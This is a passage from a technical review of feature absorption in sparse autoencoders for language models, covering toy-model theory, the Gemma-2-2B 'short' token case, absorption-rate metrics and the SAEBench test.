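The theorem's proof would also work for four unrelated concepts, because it relies only on the four breeds sharing a latent, not on their all being dogs. The result is therefore not specific to absorption. With enough latents, reconstruction alone favours giving every breed its own latent rather than stopping after one. If the four directions are perpendicular and equally weighted, the lowest possible error is 3 with one shared latent, 2 once Border Collie has its own, and 0 when every breed does. This calculation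 isn't in the paper.

Two assumptions limit how far the theorem applies to holes in language-model SAEs. The loss has no sparsity penalty, so the theorem can't predict whether a stronger penalty makes holes more likely. The simplified loss also keeps only inputs with a single feature, which excludes inputs where a parent and a child occur together as separate directions. The two-feature proof depends on those inputs. In the theorem, "dog" is a group of breeds with no direction of its own in the data. The simplification is guaranteed to be accurate only when features are very rare. Its error bound is n²C(1 − S)², where *n* is the number of features, 1 − S is the chance that a given feature is present, and *C* is the largest squared error on any input. With one feature per input on average, 1 − S = 1/n and the bound equals *C*, which is too loose to be useful.

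### A threshold for a different kind of absorption

*HiPACE* does include the penalty and derives the value at which one way of coding a family of concepts becomes cheaper than another. Let *v* be the direction of a parent such as "fruit", and let r₁, r₂ and so on be directions specific to each child, all perpendicular and of length 1. Child *i* has the direction v + αrᵢ, where α sets how far the children differ from their parent. When *k* children are present, the activation is the sum

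kv + α(r₁ + … + r_k).

The cost is the squared error plus λ for each active latent. With one latent per child, the SAE uses *k* latents and rebuilds the input exactly, at a cost of λk. With a single latent for the parent, it uses one latent, writes kv and misses every child-specific part. These parts are perpendicular and each has squared length α², so the error is α²k and the cost is λ + α²k. The parent's latent is cheaper when

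λ + α²k < λk, or λ > α²k/(k − 1) = λc.

For *k* = 2 and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.25 × 2/1 = 0.5. At that penalty, both options have a loss of 1. The threshold falls to 0.33 with four children present and approaches α², here 0.25, as *k* grows.

*HiPACE* calls the second option "parent absorption" because the parent's latent replaces its children. Chanin and colleagues use "absorption" the other way around, for latents that carry the parent's direction in addition to their own concept. The latents in the first option, "child coding", resemble these because they also carry the parent's direction, and raising λ past the threshold *removes* them.

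With one active child, using the parent's latent adds λ + α² to the loss and using the child's adds λ, so the threshold is never reached. This is usually the case in the spelling example, where a token is "short" or "snake" but not both.

A comparison that the paper's theorem leaves out connects its model to the two-feature proof. A clean dictionary would have one latent for *v* and one for each rᵢ:

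| Latents in the dictionary | Active latents | Squared error | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Parent only: v | 1 | α²k | λ + α²k |
| Children carrying the parent: v + αrᵢ | k | 0 | λk |
| Parent and children separate: v and rᵢ | k + 1 | 0 | λ(k + 1) |

The loss in the second row is always λ lower than in the third, for any penalty above zero and any number of active children. Absorption as Chanin and colleagues define it therefore has no threshold in this model. The paper's appendix similarly lists skipped subsets of a concept as a separate notion that the theorem doesn't predict.

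*HiPACE* reports that the formula predicted the transition within 15% in all 30 synthetic settings, but this check involved no trained SAE. A program computed the two losses for sampled inputs and recorded the penalty at which the parent's latent had the lower loss on at least half of the inputs with two or more active children. The result confirms the algebra and the use of the most common *k* to represent a mixture. When the researchers trained TopK SAEs on 16 settings, the transition came within one budget step of the prediction in 12. The four misses were all in the largest families, with 16 children, where the SAEs kept a parent latent together with child-specific ones.

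The researchers tested the theory on a real model using public SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small open language model, and families of words from WordNet, a lexical database. They preregistered the prediction that the higher a family's estimated threshold, the less often a single latent would be the strongest across the family's words. They required a correlation of −0.6 or lower but got +0.41, largely because family size distorted the measure. They then used 50 families to develop a second measure, the gap between how well decoder columns match the parent's direction and how well they match the children's. They settled the procedure before applying it to unseen families, where they found correlations of −0.605 at layer 6 (75 families) and −0.914 at layer 11 (41 families), controlling for family size. Random groupings of words didn't reproduce these correlations.

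The frozen second test makes chance an unlikely explanation. But with family size controlled, most of the remaining variation in the estimated threshold comes from α², so the finding is roughly that the parent's advantage in the decoder shrinks as the children differ more from one another. This agrees with the order the theory predicts, but it doesn't show that any latent misses a case. In a further experiment, adding a parent's direction to the model's activations raised the parent category's score by a median of 0.0523. Adding a child's direction raised it by the same amount, so the experiment couldn't distinguish parent from child.

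A high cosine between a latent's encoder row and decoder column doesn't rule out feature hedging, although *HiPACE* also argues that it does, citing a median of 0.94 for the latents it examined. A latent that mixes correlated features in the same proportions in its row and its column has a cosine of 1. The cosine is more informative about absorption, which makes the row and column point in different directions. In the two-feature model, full absorption gives a cosine of 0.71, and 0.94 corresponds to δ of about 0.36.

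### Does a wider SAE help?

Dorrell finds that, for the L1 loss without an encoder and with enough latents available, the optimum adds latents that point directly at inputs until each direction in which data lie, measured from the decoder's offset, has its own latent. Inputs within a distance λ of the offset need no latent. Extra width would therefore split features more and more finely, and a general latent would lose more of its cases.

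Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, predict nearly the opposite. They assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of "atomic" features, with at most *K* present in any input. Under certain conditions on the data, they prove that wider SAEs recover more of these features, starting with the most common. They extend the result, with an adjustment, to data in which a child feature occurs only with its parent. If splitting removes a parent at a moderate width, the parent should then reappear alongside its children in a wider SAE.

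The two predictions assume different ways of enforcing sparsity. An L1 penalty always rewards merging parent and child. Peng and colleagues instead allow up to *K* active latents and minimise only reconstruction error, so a large enough *K* removes that reward, as the limit of three did in the earlier BatchTopK example. A large *K* doesn't by itself penalise absorption, however. They stress that the sparsity has to be chosen appropriately, but nobody knows the right *K* for a real model.

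They tested the theory on two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the features recovered at a width of roughly 4,000 had matches in all five wider SAEs. In three hierarchies (word prefixes, geography and species), recovery at every level was highest at one of the two largest widths, and some parents disappeared at middle widths and came back at larger ones. This is the best evidence so far that more width can restore a general latent, but it comes from vectors for whole texts. In language-model SAEs, Chanin and colleagues had found that absorption got worse with width.

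Width plays a smaller role in Plascencia's crowded toy model. At one setting, doubling the SAE from 256 to 512 latents raised the share of features with their own closely matching latent from 0.1% to 3.6%, more than any change in penalty or nesting did. An intermediate penalty worked best. With half the pairs nested, the median feature's best match rose to a cosine of 0.73 as the penalty increased, then fell to 0.58 at the strongest penalty, where the codes had also become denser. Raising an L1 penalty evidently doesn't always make the code sparser, so we can't use λ alone to judge whether more sparsity pressure leaves more holes.

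### Whether the true features can be recovered

A hole would be easier to repair if the data determined the true features. Peng and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the data do. Any dictionary that describes every input exactly must either match the atomic one or use more latents, in total or per input. If it uses fewer in total, it needs at least twice as many per input. Plascencia cites a separate argument by Klindt and colleagues that sparse coding can, in principle, recover features in superposition.

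The uniqueness proof, however, assumes that for every choice of *K* features, there are inputs that contain only those features and vary freely in all of them. If a child feature never occurs without its parent, no such inputs exist for a choice that includes the child but not the parent, so the theorem does not cover strict nesting. It could not be extended to do so, because the absorbed dictionary in the two-feature example is exact and sparser than the clean one. A search for the sparsest exact dictionary will therefore select the absorbed one, however much data is available. Recovering the clean pair requires a further assumption about what counts as a feature.

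Even when features aren't nested, an SAE that could recover them in principle may fail to do so in training. Tang and colleagues built artificial data from 1,000 independent features in 768 dimensions, with about ten present at a time, and trained SAEs with 16,000 latents. At a match of 0.95 or better, judged by encoder rows, a TopK SAE recovered 85% of the features, while ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none. TopK recovered all 1,000 when limited to 32 active latents and 87% when limited to 128. The ReLU failure resembles Plascencia's diffuse phase, and the TopK results suggest that the training design is at least part of the cause. Because the features were independent, the experiment didn't test whether TopK would keep a parent feature's latent free of holes.

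## A case in Gemma 2: the word "short"

To find the cases that a latent misses in a language model, researchers need a concept with a known label for every token, so Chanin and colleagues used the token's first letter. In 2024 they set out to test how well SAE latents match linear probes on this task, and absorption was part of their explanation for why the latents did worse.

It is not obvious that a language model represents first letters, because it receives "dog" as a single unit rather than three letters and has to learn the spelling from its training text. Models learn spelling well enough that some people call this a "spelling miracle", a phrase that appears in *Linear encoding of character level information in GPT-J*, a forum post about an older open model.

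Chanin and colleagues checked that Gemma-2-2B can name the first letter of a token. With ten examples in the prompt, it did so with high accuracy regardless of the token's length, though it got worse at spelling out whole tokens as they grew longer.

### A probe and its nearest latent

Each prompt contains a few worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and "mirth has the first letter: M". It ends with an unfinished one, such as "dog has the first letter:", which the model should complete with D. Chanin and colleagues recorded the activation at the token "dog". Because the model reads from left to right, this activation can reflect the earlier examples but not the words after "dog". They used only single tokens made up of English letters, with or without a leading space. They trained logistic-regression probes on 80% of these tokens and tested both the probes and the latents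 on the other 20%.

The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's (2024) collection of hundreds of open SAEs for two Gemma 2 models. For each letter, Chanin and colleagues picked the latent whose encoder row had the highest cosine with the probe's direction. Usually one latent, or at most a couple, had a much higher cosine than the rest. A second method, which trains a sparse probe on the latents and keeps the latent with the largest weight, gave nearly identical results. So if these latents score badly, a poor choice of latent is unlikely to be the reason.

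One of the SAEs reads the activation after layer 3 and has 16,384 latents. Its L0 is 59, so about one latent in 280 fires on a given token. Its latent 6510 looks like a detector for "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. If the latent's precision were perfect, its recall would be 0.81/(2 − 0.81), or 68%, and it would miss about a third of the tokens that start with S.

A latent's public page wouldn't show these misses. Neuronpedia, a website with pages on the latents of public SAEs, has one for latent 12380 in the same SAE. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, labeled this latent "the letter 'A' with varying case and in different contexts". The page lists the output tokens that the latent promotes most, headed by forms of "A" and "An", and reports that the latent fires on 0.258% of tokens. That would be about 12,000 firings in the 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens behind the page. The page doesn't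 count the A-words on which the latent did not fire, and the label leaves it unclear whether the latent should fire on "apple".

### Latent 1085 fires instead

Chanin and colleagues looked at a prompt with a series of S-words. Latent 6510 fired on all of them except "short". The probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it, so the information was there. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of this one word, such as "short" and "SHORT", fired instead.

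The amount that a latent adds along the probe's direction is its firing strength times the cosine between its decoder column and the probe. For latent 1085, the cosine is only 0.12, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it supplies a similar amount of the S direction: 5 × 0.12 is the same as 1 × 0.6. (Chanin and colleagues word this as a comparison on "short" itself, where latent 6510 is silent. Presumably they mean its usual strength on other S-words.)

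Full absorption gives a cosine of 0.71 in the two-feature model, where parent and child have equal strength. The cosine here is only 0.12 because the "short" latent also has to represent everything else that the activation contains about the word, and the first letter is a minor part of the total. The cosine implies that the rest is about eight times as strong as the S component, since √(1 − 0.12²)/0.12 ≈ 8.3.

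This means absorption lowers the SAE's loss. If the S component is 1, the rest is 8.3, and decoder columns have length 1, separate latents would have an L1 penalty of 8.3 + 1 = 9.3, while a single latent for both would have a penalty of √(8.3² + 1), or about 8.4. Merging them removes more than nine-tenths of the penalty for the S latent. The layer 3 SAE uses JumpReLU, which is usually trained with an L0 penalty. Under that penalty, merging reduces the number of active latents by one.

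### Two ablations

To test whether the model uses what latent 1085 writes, Chanin and colleagues measured how strongly it preferred the right letter. For "short", they took the logit of S, which is the raw score the model gives to S as the next token, and subtracted the average logit of the other 25 letters:

m = g(S) − (1/25) Σ g(l), summed over every letter l other than S.

They then ablated each latent in turn, keeping the SAE's reconstruction error in the activation, and recorded how far *m* fell. Ablating latent 1085 lowered *m* by more than 6, while the effects of all the other latents were well below 0.5. A drop of 6 in *m* means the odds of S against another letter shrink, on a geometric average, by a factor of e⁶, or about 400. Whether the model then gives a wrong answer depends on how large S's lead was before the ablation.

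The result doesn't yet single out the S direction. Latent 1085 also writes the rest of what the activation holds about "short", and a later layer might work out the letter from the identity of the word. Chanin and colleagues therefore repeated the ablation after removing the probe's direction from the latent by projection:

d′ = d − (d · p)p

where *d* is the latent's decoder column and *p* is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. Ablating the latent now takes away only *d′*. With a cosine of 0.12, *d′* still has more than 99% of the length of *d*, yet the latent no longer had a significant effect.

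So the model's answer on "short" depends on the small component along the probe's direction, which the SAE assigns to latent 1085. This rules out the simplest argument that latent 6510 is correct not to activate, which is that the model doesn't represent "starts with S" on this token.

The test has to be run at an early layer. On a sample prompt, Chanin and colleagues found that around layer 18 the model's attention, which moves information between tokens, copies the letter from the word to the end of the prompt. After that, changing the activation at the word has little effect on the answer, whether or not a latent has absorbed the letter.

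### What keeps the S latent off

The ablations cover one token in one SAE. They show that absorption can occur in a real language model, but not how common it is. Chanin and colleagues developed a separate measure for that. The ablations also act on the latents' output, so they don't explain why latent 6510 failed to fire.

In the two-feature model, the parent's encoder row subtracts the child's direction. For "short", a small subtraction would be enough. If the rest of the word's content is 8.3 times as strong as the S component, an encoder row that subtracts 0.12 of that content's direction would output 1 − 0.12 × 8.3, or roughly zero. The row would remain almost perpendicular to the direction it subtracts, so it could make similar small subtractions for many other words. This calculation shows that latent 6510 could work this way, but not that it does.

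Measurements from other SAEs suggest that the answer depends on the training design. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, ran the first-letter task on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 36 ReLU and TopK SAEs. They examined tokens on which a more specific latent fires and the letter's own latent doesn't. In TopK SAEs with a budget of 20, the encoder still gave the letter's latent a positive value on 85% to 96% of these tokens, compared with 2% to 12% for a random latent. The letter's latent stayed off because other latents had higher values and filled the budget, not because its encoder row had cancelled the letter. With budgets of 80 or more, the letter's latent had a median rank between 500 and 2,900, far too low to be selected.

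In the ReLU SAEs, the letter's latent had a value of zero or below on such tokens but still ranked among the top 0.3% to 3% of all latents. Zhang and colleagues also found that the encoder rows of specific latents and their parents are nearly perpendicular. This is compatible with the subtraction in the two-feature model. Full absorption in that model gives the rows a cosine of −0.71, but the same mechanism requires a cosine of only about −0.12 when the child is as dominant as "short".

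Zhang and colleagues describe a second S case, in a TopK SAE with about 4,000 latents and an L0 of 40. Its S latent has a recall of 0.77 and misses 682 of the S-tokens in the test set. By their criterion, other latents absorb 486 of these, and latent 2108 alone absorbs 306. Latent 2108 fires on tokens such as "stal", "stasis" and "STOR", and its decoder column has a cosine of 0.476 with the S probe, four times the figure for the "short" latent. Their criterion measures how much of the S direction a latent writes and doesn't involve an ablation, so this case is weaker evidence about what the model uses.

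It also fits the theory less well. Latent 2108 fires on 4,379 tokens, and only 56% of them start with S. The others contain "st" further in, as "isStatic" and "RestController" do. The concept "contains st" therefore overlaps with "starts with S" rather than being a child of it. In the toy models, such exceptions add reconstruction error, though they may add less here than it seems. Zhang and colleagues found that the latents for letters often respond to a letter near the start of a token as well as in first place, so the S direction might partly fit a token such as "estanding". Either way, a large hole formed without the strict nesting found with "short".

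### Precision and recall across Gemma Scope

Chanin and colleagues compared probes and latents across the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, from layer 0 to layer 25. The F1 scores varied widely, but no SAE matched the probe. Letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with a high L0.

A plausible reason is competition for places. When few latents can fire, one that reports only the first letter has to displace one that describes the word more fully, so it fires only where the letter accounts for a good deal of the activation. When many can fire, it also fires on weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues' results for TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents have the same pattern. These are averages over the 26 letters for the latent closest to each probe:

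| L0 | Precision | F1 | Letters on which the latent fires for at least half the tokens |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.3 |
| 160 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| 640 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 8.9 |

At an L0 of 40, the typical latent is right when it fires but misses more than half of the tokens that start with its letter. At an L0 of 640, it fires on most of the tokens for each of about nine starting letters, so it can hardly be called a latent for any one of them.

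The intermediate value is best in this table, but Chanin and colleagues caution against looking for a single optimal L0. In Gemma Scope, the average F1 score peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 and about 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25. The best value also differed by letter, from the lowest L0 available for rare letters such as Z to around 30 to 50 for others. An SAE has one L0 for all its concepts, so a setting that suits the Z latent may be wrong for the S latent. The SAE with the hole at "short" has an L0 of 59, close to the best range for its layer, so an extreme setting doesn't explain the hole.

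### Low recall without absorption

Recall alone doesn't measure absorption, because a latent can miss a token for other reasons. The separate latents for "l" and "L" described earlier each miss many L-words because the concept has split by case. An SAE may also have no latent for the letter, so even the best match will have poor recall. Zhang and colleagues found this in ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50. Even when they used several latents for each letter, together these fired on only 9% to 70% of its tokens. No other latent carried the letter's direction on the tokens these latents missed.

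A third possibility is that the model represents the letter only weakly on some tokens. The B latents in these SAEs tended to miss Indonesian verbs with the prefix "ber-", and the M latents missed verbs with the related prefix "meN-". Among the verbs that the probe classified correctly but the letter's latents missed, only 1 of 84 "ber-" verbs and 6 of 243 "meN-" verbs met the criterion for absorption. A correct probe and an inactive latent are therefore not enough to establish absorption either, because another latent must carry the missing direction, as latent 1085 does on "short".

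For each letter, Zhang and colleagues took the most specific latent that fires on at least 70% of the letter's tokens. Only 19% of the tokens that these latents missed were cases of absorption. Across SAEs, the overall rate of misses had a correlation of just 0.15 with the rate of absorption. The correlation rose to 0.95 when they counted only the misses on which another latent associated with the letter fired.

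The 19% is an average over very different SAEs. In TopK SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and an L0 of at most 80, absorbing latents accounted for 50% to 71% of a letter's misses. In the sparsest ReLU SAEs, where recall was also poor, absorption explained almost none of the misses.

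## Detecting and measuring missed cases

Chanin and colleagues found the hole at "short" by inspecting a prompt. To count holes in hundreds of SAEs, they needed to distinguish absorption from the other causes of low recall without manual inspection. Their measure, the absorption rate, automates the probe and ablation tests they used on "short".

### The absorption rate

For each letter and each SAE, the procedure has five steps:

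1. Find the letter's main latents, the small set that together detects the letter.
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If there are more than 200, draw 200 at random and estimate the total from them.
3. On each of these tokens, estimate how much ablating each latent would lower *m*, the model's preference for the right letter.
4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and leads the next latent's effect by at least 1.0.
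5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

The first step uses k-sparse probing, which tests how well a concept can be read from only *k* latents. Chanin and colleagues train a logistic regression on all the latents with an L1 penalty on its weights, keep the *k* latents with the largest weights, and train an ordinary probe on those alone. They start with one latent and keep adding more as long as each one raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.

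This rule is meant to recognise harmless feature splitting. In the layer 0 SAE with separate latents for "l" and "L", the upper-case latent misses every lower-case word, and the lower-case latent misses every upper-case word. Adding the second latent raises F1 by about 0.08, while each further latent adds less than 0.01. The first two therefore count as main latents, and a lower-case word is not counted as a miss just because the upper-case latent does not fire on it. For the letter N, no second latent raises F1 noticeably, so N has one main latent.

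The third step uses integrated gradients because ablating thousands of latents one by one on every missed token would be slow. This method approximates the effect of each ablation by adding up the slope of *m* along a path from a baseline to the actual activation.

Suppose the probe classifies 1,000 S-tokens correctly, the main latents miss 150 of them, and 60 of those 150 pass the ablation test. The absorption rate is 60/1,000, or 6%, but absorption accounts for 40% of the misses. Absorption can therefore account for a large share of the misses even when the absorption rate is low.

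### What the thresholds do

Chanin and colleagues set the thresholds by inspecting examples, and they describe each value as roughly the middle of a range that gives similar results:

| Threshold | Value | Range they consider workable |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rise in F1 that admits another main latent | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Cosine between the absorbing latent and the probe | 0.025 | 0 to 0.05 |
| Lead of its ablation effect over the next latent | 1.0 | 0.5 to 3.0 |

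The F1 threshold can hide absorption, a problem the paper doesn't discuss. In its four-feature toy model, the parent's latent has perfect precision and 80% recall, so its F1 score is 0.89. Adding the child's latent raises F1 by 0.11 to 1.00, and the threshold is only 0.03. The rule would therefore count the absorbing latent as a second main latent, find no missed inputs and report no absorption. With the same parent latent, a child needs to cover only about 5% of the parent's cases to reach the threshold.

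This matters little for spelling, because the test counts each vocabulary token once and the variants of "short" are a handful among thousands of tokens that start with S. For a concept with a few common children, the same rule could hide the largest holes.

The cosine threshold is a deliberately weak filter. It removes latents plainly unrelated to the letter before the ablation, which takes more compute. Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, so the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√2,304, or about 0.021. About one random direction in nine would therefore exceed the threshold of 0.025. Most of the absorbing latents that Chanin and colleagues detected had cosines of 0.05 to 0.15, which random directions reach far less often.

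The ablation threshold largely determines which tokens are counted. Requiring a lead of 1.0 limits the count to tokens on which one latent clearly dominates. For "short", the lead was more than 5. The exact definition of *m* matters less. The rates in layers 0 to 3 of Gemma-2-2B hardly changed when Chanin and colleagues compared the right letter with the highest-scoring wrong letter instead of with the average wrong letter.

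### Holes in every SAE tested

Chanin and colleagues applied the measure to the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, in layers 0 to 17. They also trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on the early layers of two other small open models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK SAEs on those of Llama. They found absorption in every SAE they tested. The SAEs with an L1 penalty were otherwise ordinary, with an L0 between 25 and 110, and they explained 74% to 89% of the variance in the activations.

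In Gemma Scope, the rate was higher in wider SAEs and in SAEs with a lower L0, but it showed no obvious pattern across layers. The most affected letters also varied widely between SAEs, so a clean S latent in one SAE is little evidence that the S latent in another is clean.

The measured absorption rate may fall at higher L0 partly because of how it is defined. When more latents can fire, a letter's latent is more likely to fire weakly on a token than to not fire at all, and the absorption rate doesn't count weak firing. Two later results make it unlikely that this explains the whole trend. Zhang and colleagues measured absorption with a probe criterion and again found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs, both ReLU and TopK. A benchmark that counts weak firing, described below, also shows less absorption at higher L0.

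### What the rate leaves out

Chanin and colleagues call their measure a conservative baseline that probably underestimates absorption. It counts an input only if the main latents don't fire at all. In the toy run where the parent's strength varied, the parent's latent still fired at 0.22 on a child input with the parent at strength 1. The measure wouldn't count that input, even though the child's latent supplied most of the parent's direction.

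The metric also requires a single dominant latent. If two latents each carry half of the S direction on some token, their ablation effects might be 3.0 and 2.8. The lead is then 0.2, which is too small for the token to count. Later manual inspection of some SAEs found that most cases of absorption involved weak firing, several absorbing latents, or both, so the undercount may be large.

The rate could also be too high, because the automatic procedure omits the second ablation at "short", which showed that the effect came from the letter and not from the identity of the word. Without that check, a latent for a word could be wrongly counted as absorption if later layers work out the letter from the word itself and the latent's cosine with the probe happens to exceed 0.025.

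The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention has by then copied the letter to the end of the prompt. A rate near zero in layer 20 would therefore not be evidence that the SAE there is free of absorption. Chanin and colleagues believe that absorption continues in the later layers, but they can't use this method to show that the model uses the absorbing latents' output.

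Applying the method to concepts other than spelling requires a prompt that reliably makes the model output the concept as a single token. Such a prompt is easy to write for a word's first letter but hard to write for a concept like sarcasm.

### The version in SAEBench

Chanin and colleagues suggested three changes that would remove these limits: measure the share of the probe's direction that a latent supplies instead of using ablation, let several latents split the absorption, and allow the main latents to fire weakly. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight tests for SAEs, adopted all three in its absorption test, which Chanin helped to implement.

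The quantity behind the test is a latent's projection, its firing strength times the cosine between its decoder column and the probe. The procedure picks main latents much as before, with at most ten per letter. A token then gets a score above zero if it meets three conditions:

- The probe classifies it correctly.
- The projections of the main latents add up to less than the projection of the activation itself.
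- Other latents supply at least a minimum share of the activation's projection.

For such a token, the absorption score is

score = (projection from other latents) / (projection from other latents + projection from main latents)

Only latents with a positive projection count as "other". All remaining tokens score zero. The SAE's score is the average over all test tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

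In an invented example, a token's activation has a projection of 10 on the S probe. The S latent does not fire, but a "short" latent with a cosine of 0.12 to the probe fires at 40. It contributes 40 × 0.12 = 4.8, which is 48% of the activation's projection, and this percentage is compared with the minimum share. The score instead divides by the SAE's total contribution in the S direction, giving 4.8/(4.8 + 0), or 100%, because the S latent contributes nothing.

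In the default settings of SAEBench, the minimum share is zero and any number of latents may contribute. The formula then gives these scores when the activation's projection is 10:

| From main latents | From other latents | Other latents' share of the activation's projection | Score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 4.8 | 48% | 100% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1% | 100% |
| 3.2 | 4.8 | 48% | 60% |
| 9.9 | 4.8 | 48% | 33% |
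| 10 | 4.8 | 48% | 0% |

The second row is the most troubling because an SAE that fails to represent the letter on this token gets the same score as one that has moved the letter into another latent. Setting a minimum share above zero would separate the two cases. The score also drops from 33% to zero between the last two rows because of a tiny change in the main latent.

Chance overlaps can also raise the score. Suppose 60 unrelated latents each fire at a strength of 10, with decoder columns in random directions. About half have a slightly positive cosine with the probe and together supply a projection of about 5. The other half supply about −5, so the two groups cancel in the reconstruction, but the score counts only the positive half. If the main latent supplies a projection of 9, the score is 5/(5 + 9), or 36%, without any absorption. Real decoder columns aren't random, so this is a rough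 illustration and not an estimate of the error in published scores, but it shows why a score needs to be compared with what random directions would give.

The change lets the SAEBench test work in every layer and detect partial absorption. The test takes about 26 minutes per SAE on a single consumer graphics card, after about half an hour of preparation. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs of seven designs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160m. In Gemma, absorption fell as L0 rose. It grew with width in every design, though only slightly in one. The pattern in Pythia was substantially different, which they attribute to the smaller model's weaker representations of concepts such as spelling.

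### Reading published scores

Later papers often report two numbers from this test. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) describes them as mean absorption and full absorption. Mean absorption is the fractional score above. Full absorption is the share of tokens on which all the main latents fall below an activation threshold while another latent explains a substantial part of the letter's representation. Full absorption is more similar to the original rate, but it doesn't involve ablation.

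Mean and full absorption can differ greatly. For an existing SAE on the language model Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi measured a mean absorption of 66.1% and a full absorption of 17.0%. Much of the mean absorption must come from tokens where the main letter latents still fire, or where no single other latent explains much of the letter. The 66.1% therefore does not mean that the letter latents fail to fire on two-thirds of their tokens.

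Papers also differ on whether a higher score is better. Karvonen and colleagues report one minus the absorption score so that higher is better, as in their other tests. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) does the same for both the mean and the full score. Dalili and Mahdavi report the absorption score itself, so lower is better.

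Small differences between two SAEs' scores call for more caution than published comparisons usually show. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the evaluations in SAEBench by repeating them with new random seeds, following them through training and comparing them with known features in artificial data. Two failed badly, and one of those gave worse scores the longer an SAE trained. Chanin left out the absorption test because it diagnoses one specific fault and doesn't measure overall quality, so its noise remains unaudited.

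The artificial data in that audit would suit the task because their true features are known. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 form 128 trees. Each feature in a tree has up to four children, which can be present only when their parent is. One could count exactly how often a parent's latent fails to activate when a child is present, and check whether the absorption score rises and falls with that count.

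*Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, a post by kubadvorak, compares projection and ablation measures of absorption for the property of being capitalised. When a single dominant latent was required, the projection measure gave an absorption rate of 0.12, compared with 0.03 for random directions. Under the ablation measure, none of the 727 candidate tokens in Gemma-2-2B and none of the 273 in Gemma-2-9B counted as absorption.

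The ablation result of zero out of 727 puts the true rate for ablation below about 0.4% with 95% confidence, but it doesn't settle which measure is right about the SAE. The projections may indicate absorption that isn't there. But ablation could also miss real absorption, because it only finds latents that affect the model's output, and the post describes capitalisation as spread over many latents, with no sign that the output depends on it. The evidence covers one property and comes from a personal blog post, which describes the effect as small.

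### Concepts other than spelling

The original study tested only first letters, as the forum post *looking for feature absorption automatically* points out. First letters are convenient to test because every token's label is known, but they aren't very representative of the concepts people care about. The WordNet test in *HiPACE* covered many more concepts, but it compared decoder directions rather than counting missed cases.

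Dalili and Mahdavi extended the absorption test to ten families of concepts: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. They took occurrences of each family's members from the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text, so the result doesn't depend on a prompt that asks for the concept. They trained SAEs of three established designs on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, each with about 25,000 latents and a target L0 of 120. The best of the three had a mean family absorption of 46.4%.

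This is good evidence that the pattern isn't peculiar to spelling. The number itself is harder to interpret, for two reasons.

The rule for choosing main latents treats small and large families differently. If an SAE has no general weekday latent but a perfect latent for each day, and all days are equally common, each added latent raises F1 by about 0.08 or more. All seven then become main latents, and absorption is zero. If an SAE has a perfect latent for each of 100 equally common countries, the first latent gives an F1 of 0.02 and a second adds only 0.02, which is below the 0.03 threshold. The rule stops at one latent, and the tokens for the other 99 countries look absorbed. The SAE has split both families in the same way, but measured absorption would be zero for weekdays and close to 100% for countries. If the family test keeps the 0.03 rule, an average over ten families of different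 sizes mixes splitting with absorption in unknown proportions.

The other difficulty is that a family may not have a single direction. In Mistral-7B, the activations for the months lie on a ring, and so do those for the weekdays. Dalili and Mahdavi argue that an ordinary SAE, in which each latent has one direction, needs several latents to cover such a shape. If the "main" latent doesn't fire on October, that may be because October lies on the far side of the ring rather than because an October latent has absorbed a separate "month" feature. In both cases the label "months" misdescribes when the latent fires, but the remedies would differ.

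### Signs that need no labels

Every method so far needs a labelled concept, and most latents don't have one. Chanin and colleagues suggest that a low cosine similarity between a latent's encoder row and decoder column might reveal absorption without a label. In their toy models, absorption makes the two point in different directions, but they note that other causes could produce the same asymmetry.

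Such causes are common. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a study of SAEs on text embeddings, found an average cosine similarity of only 0.57 between each latent's encoder row and decoder column. The cosine was lower for latents that closely resemble others, since these latents need encoder rows that correct for the resemblance, whether or not they have holes.

The normal level of asymmetry also depends on the model and the layer, so no single cutoff would work for all SAEs. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) measured an average cosine of about 0.8 in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, but about 0.55 in the early layers. In a set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, the average was well below the Gemma values at every depth. A cosine of 0.6 would be low for a latent in Gemma's middle layers but normal for one in its early layers.

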